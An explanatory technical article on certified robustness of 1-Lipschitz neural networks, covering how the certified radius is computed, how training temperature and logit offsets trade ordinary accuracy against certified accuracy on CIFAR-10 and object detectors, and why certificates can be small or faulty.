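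Constraining the Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a network robust. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing an ordinary network's logits by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz but no more robust.

### The certified radius

The difference between two logits is the logit vector multiplied by a vector with one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. That second vector has length √2. If the input moves by a distance r, the logit vector moves by at most Lr, so the difference between any two logits changes by at most √2·L·r. The predicted class cannot change until the gap closes, which gives

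certified radius = logit gap / (√2·L)

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image the logits (0.5, 0.1, 0), with the first class correct. The gap between the top two logits is 0.4, so the certified radius is 0.4/1.414, or about 0.283. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this is just over 72/255, one of the distances that papers usually report. Béthune and colleagues make each logit 1-Lipschitz separately, instead of the whole vector. The difference between two logits can then change at a rate of up to 2, so the same gap certifies a radius of 0.2.

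A large gap is weak evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary 56-layer network with a 1-Lipschitz one on a CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

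Certified accuracy at a distance ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

Changing the temperature after training does not affect the certificate. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing the logits by T divides both the gap and the Lipschitz constant by T, so T cancels. At T = 0.01, the logits in the example become (50, 10, 0). The gap is now 40, but L is 100, so the radius is still 0.283. If the radius appears larger after rescaling, L has not been updated.

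### What the training temperature changes

The gap is zero at the decision boundary, so in a 1-Lipschitz network it can be at most √2 times the image's distance from the boundary. An image 0.5 away from the boundary has a gap of at most 0.71, however long the network trains. An ordinary network has no such limit. Béthune and colleagues trained one on MNIST and found that the largest stretch factor among its layers grew fivefold over 25 epochs, while accuracy stayed at about 99%. They also prove that an ordinary network's cross-entropy can approach zero only if its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. Among 1-Lipschitz functions, the loss does reach a minimum, and which function attains it depends on T.

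Prach and Lampert multiply the loss by T, which cancels the factor of 1/T in the force that widens a two-class gap d and leaves 1/(1 + exp(d/T)). The table shows this force for gaps that are realistic in a 1-Lipschitz network:

| Logit gap | T = 0.05 | T = 0.25 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (misclassified) | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.0000008 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

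At T = 0.05, an image has almost no effect on training once its gap reaches 0.2, so training mostly corrects mistakes. At T = 4, widening a gap of 0.7 reduces the loss nearly as much as correcting a mistake does. A 1-Lipschitz network can only widen a gap by moving the boundary away from the image, which may bring the boundary closer to other images or move it past them. A high T therefore leads to wider gaps but more mistakes.

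Very high and very low temperatures both have drawbacks. As T grows, training comes closer to maximising only the average gap. Béthune and colleagues prove that for some pairs of perfectly separable classes, the function with the largest average gap misclassifies almost half of the inputs. A very low T removes most of the pressure for wide gaps. At T = 1/256, a 1-Lipschitz network learned 99.9% of a CIFAR-100 training set with randomised labels, but its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 on those images was only 38.2%.

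### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

Béthune and colleagues measured the effect of temperature by training the same small network on CIFAR-10 at six values. They multiply the logits by a number τ, so their τ of 8 is a T of 0.125. What they call a high temperature is therefore a low T. Distances are in the ℓ₂ norm:

| T | No attack | Certified, 36/255 | PGD, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | PGD, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
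| 0.125 | 62.79% | 30.75% | 52.5% | 2.04% | 38.8% |
| 0.25 | 62.07% | 42.89% | 56.8% | 13.08% | 44.3% |
| 0.5 | 56.83% | 44.56% | 53.5% | 23.13% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 50.97% | 43.31% | 48.2% | 29.26% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 44.97% | 39.80% | 43.4% | 30.35% | 36.9% |
| 4 | 40.64% | 37.03% | 39.5% | 29.74% | 35.1% |

Raising T from 0.125 to 2 increased certified accuracy at 108/255 from 2% to 30% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 18 points. True robust accuracy was between 2% and 39% at T = 0.125 and between 30% and 37% at T = 2, so it did not necessarily rise by 28 points and may even have fallen. Much of the gain in certified accuracy comes from proving more of the robustness that was already there, and Béthune and colleagues note that the gap between the certified and PGD figures narrows as T rises.

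At a distance of 36/255, the bounds show that the lower temperature is better in one comparison. The network trained at T = 0.5 has at least 44.56% robust accuracy, while the one trained at T = 4 has at most 39.5%. At such a short distance, the network trained at T = 4 loses more robust accuracy through its mistakes than it gains from its wider gaps.

The best temperature for ordinary accuracy also depended on the amount of data. It was 0.125 with all 50,000 training images, 0.25 with 5,000 and 0.5 with 1,000, although the differences on the smaller sets were slight. This fits the idea, suggested by the text classifier results, that a high training temperature acts as a regulariser.

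In another experiment, Béthune and colleagues changed T gradually during training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. One network started at T = 1 and another at T = 0.25, and both finished at T = 0.5. Their validation accuracies were 77.5% and 77.2%, and they predicted the same class for 93.5% of the validation images. The final temperature seems to determine the trade-off, regardless of the starting temperature.

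Prach and Lampert add an offset u to the loss:

L = T · CE( (z − u·y)/T, y )

Here y in the first argument is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so training subtracts u from the correct class's logit. The network has to lead by more than u before the loss treats the image as correctly classified. An offset of √2 corresponds to a certified radius of 1. They varied u and T together on CIFAR-10:

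| T | u | No attack | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.09 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/16 | 0.35 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 1/4 | 1.41 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 1 | 5.66 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 4 | 22.6 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

These results do not separate the effect of the temperature from that of the offset, because u is always 5.66 times T, but they show the same pattern as the first table. The best temperature rises with the distance the designer wants to certify, from 1/16 at a distance of 36/255 to 1 at a distance of 1. Raising the temperature above 1 lowers every figure.

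A comparison of methods at a single distance can therefore reflect the loss settings as much as the layer design. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports the best results on nearly every measure in a comparison of certified networks, but Prach and Lampert's largest network leads at 108/255 on CIFAR-10, with 49.0%. That network was trained with T = 1/4 and an offset aimed at a radius of 1, and it lost accuracy at shorter distances. Béthune and colleagues recommend training each design at several settings and comparing the whole curves.

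### Stronger attacks and a rule for choosing T

Chiron and colleagues tested networks at different scales with AutoAttack. They left T at 1 and fixed the Lipschitz constant at values from 1 to 128. A network with constant L and T = 1 can represent the same probabilities as one with constant 1 and T = 1/L, so the table gives the equivalent temperature. The results are averages over three CIFAR-10 networks:

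| L | Equivalent T | No attack | Certified, 36/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63.14% | 55.89% | 47.45% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 78.17% | 62.12% | 51.80% |
| 16 | 0.06 | 85.49% | 47.20% | 46.14% |
| 32 | 0.03 | 86.73% | 30.83% | 41.93% |
| 128 | 0.008 | 88.55% | 0.77% | 32.76% |

Moving from L = 128 to L = 4 lowered ordinary accuracy by 10 points but raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 19 points. Logit scale alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large under this set of attacks, so the training temperature probably changed true robustness as well as the certificates. At L = 1 the constraint was too tight, and all three figures were lower than at L = 4.

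Like the hypersphere-embedding model, the networks at the top of this table have small logits, so an evaluator who relies on PGD should lower the attack temperature.

Chiron and colleagues also propose using calibration to choose the Lipschitz constant, L. After each epoch, their method finds the temperature that best calibrates the network on held-out images and divides L by it. This tightens the constraint on an overconfident network and loosens it on an underconfident one. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. The resulting network was well calibrated and 86.59% accurate, with 34.52% certified accuracy at 36/255 and 43.29% accuracy under AutoAttack.

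This removes the need to search for L, but it does not produce the most robust network. The network with L = 4 had nearly twice the certified accuracy. It was badly underconfident, but an ordinary test temperature could correct much of that without changing the certificate. Adding an offset of 3 to the calibrated method raised certified accuracy to 63.06% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 53.04%, but lowered ordinary accuracy to 76.93%.

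### Object detection

Temperature can play the same role in other tasks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses it to balance accuracy against certified robustness in networks that assign a class to every pixel. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) applies it to object detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as name it.

Lébé and colleagues started from the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), whose shared layers feed two final parts, an object classifier and a box predictor. They constrained the shared layers and the classifier but not the box predictor, and called the result LipSSD. A second version, SLipSSD, multiplies the layers' outputs by fixed factors, which gives it a larger Lipschitz constant and better accuracy.

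The table shows mean average precision, a score out of 100 that counts a box as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box sufficiently. The attack is a 40-step PGD that increases the error in the predicted boxes. Pascal VOC contains everyday photographs with 20 types of object, and KITTI contains street scenes with three:

| Detector | VOC, no attack | VOC, box attack (ε = 3) | KITTI, no attack | KITTI, box attack (ε = 1) |
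|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 2.6 | 79.8 | 27.5 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 16.4 | 80.0 | 63.8 |
| LipSSD | 56.6 | 33.2 | 76.8 | 70.4 |

Lébé and colleagues then trained SLipSSD on Pascal VOC at several temperatures. Like Béthune and colleagues, they multiplied the logits by τ, so T = 1/τ. They applied the temperature only to the classification loss. Raising T lowered the score without an attack and raised it under an attack designed to make objects vanish from the output.

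The same trade-off appeared under the box attack. This is better evidence of a real effect, because the box loss contains neither the softmax nor the temperature, so saturation in the softmax cannot have weakened the attack. Lébé and colleagues suggest that the temperature changed the features that the shared layers learned, which is plausible because both parts of the detector depend on those layers. But the score also counts the predicted class, and altering an image to shift the boxes may change the classes too. Measuring the movement of the boxes alone would show how much of the gain is in locating objects.

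The temperature experiment covers only one dataset, one detector design and white-box attacks. Lébé and colleagues offer no certificate. A detector's output also depends on the unconstrained box part and on later steps that discard overlapping boxes, so a bound on the classifier's logits does not cover the whole system.

### Small radii, lost accuracy and faulty certificates

The certified distances are short. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an attacker who spreads an ℓ₂ change of 36/255 evenly across them can alter each by only about 0.65 of a brightness level. The usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows an ℓ₂ change of up to about 1.7. Even at the shorter ℓ₂ distance of 1, the best certified accuracy in Prach and Lampert's table was 30.8%.

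The constraint that provides the guarantee also lowers accuracy. In the experiments of Chiron and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 92.95% of unaltered images correctly, while the constrained network with L = 128 classified 88.55% correctly and had almost no certified accuracy. An adversarially trained network without the constraint was 86.99% accurate on unaltered images and 61.88% accurate under AutoAttack. The 61.88% is about 9 points higher than the best constrained network in the comparison achieved, but there is no proof that it would hold under a stronger attack.

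None of this gives a guarantee for ordinary networks. Multiplying their layers' constants gives a bound on L, but the bound is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero. The standard attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant when their inputs are unbounded. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

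A certificate can also be wrong if the software underestimates L. One common method of computing a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Béthune and colleagues tried one published type of layer and measured constants above 1. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that exposed serious flaws in another method's code. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for more images than the certificate allowed. Evaluators should also attack certified networks, since a single adversarial example inside a certified radius proves the certificate wrong.
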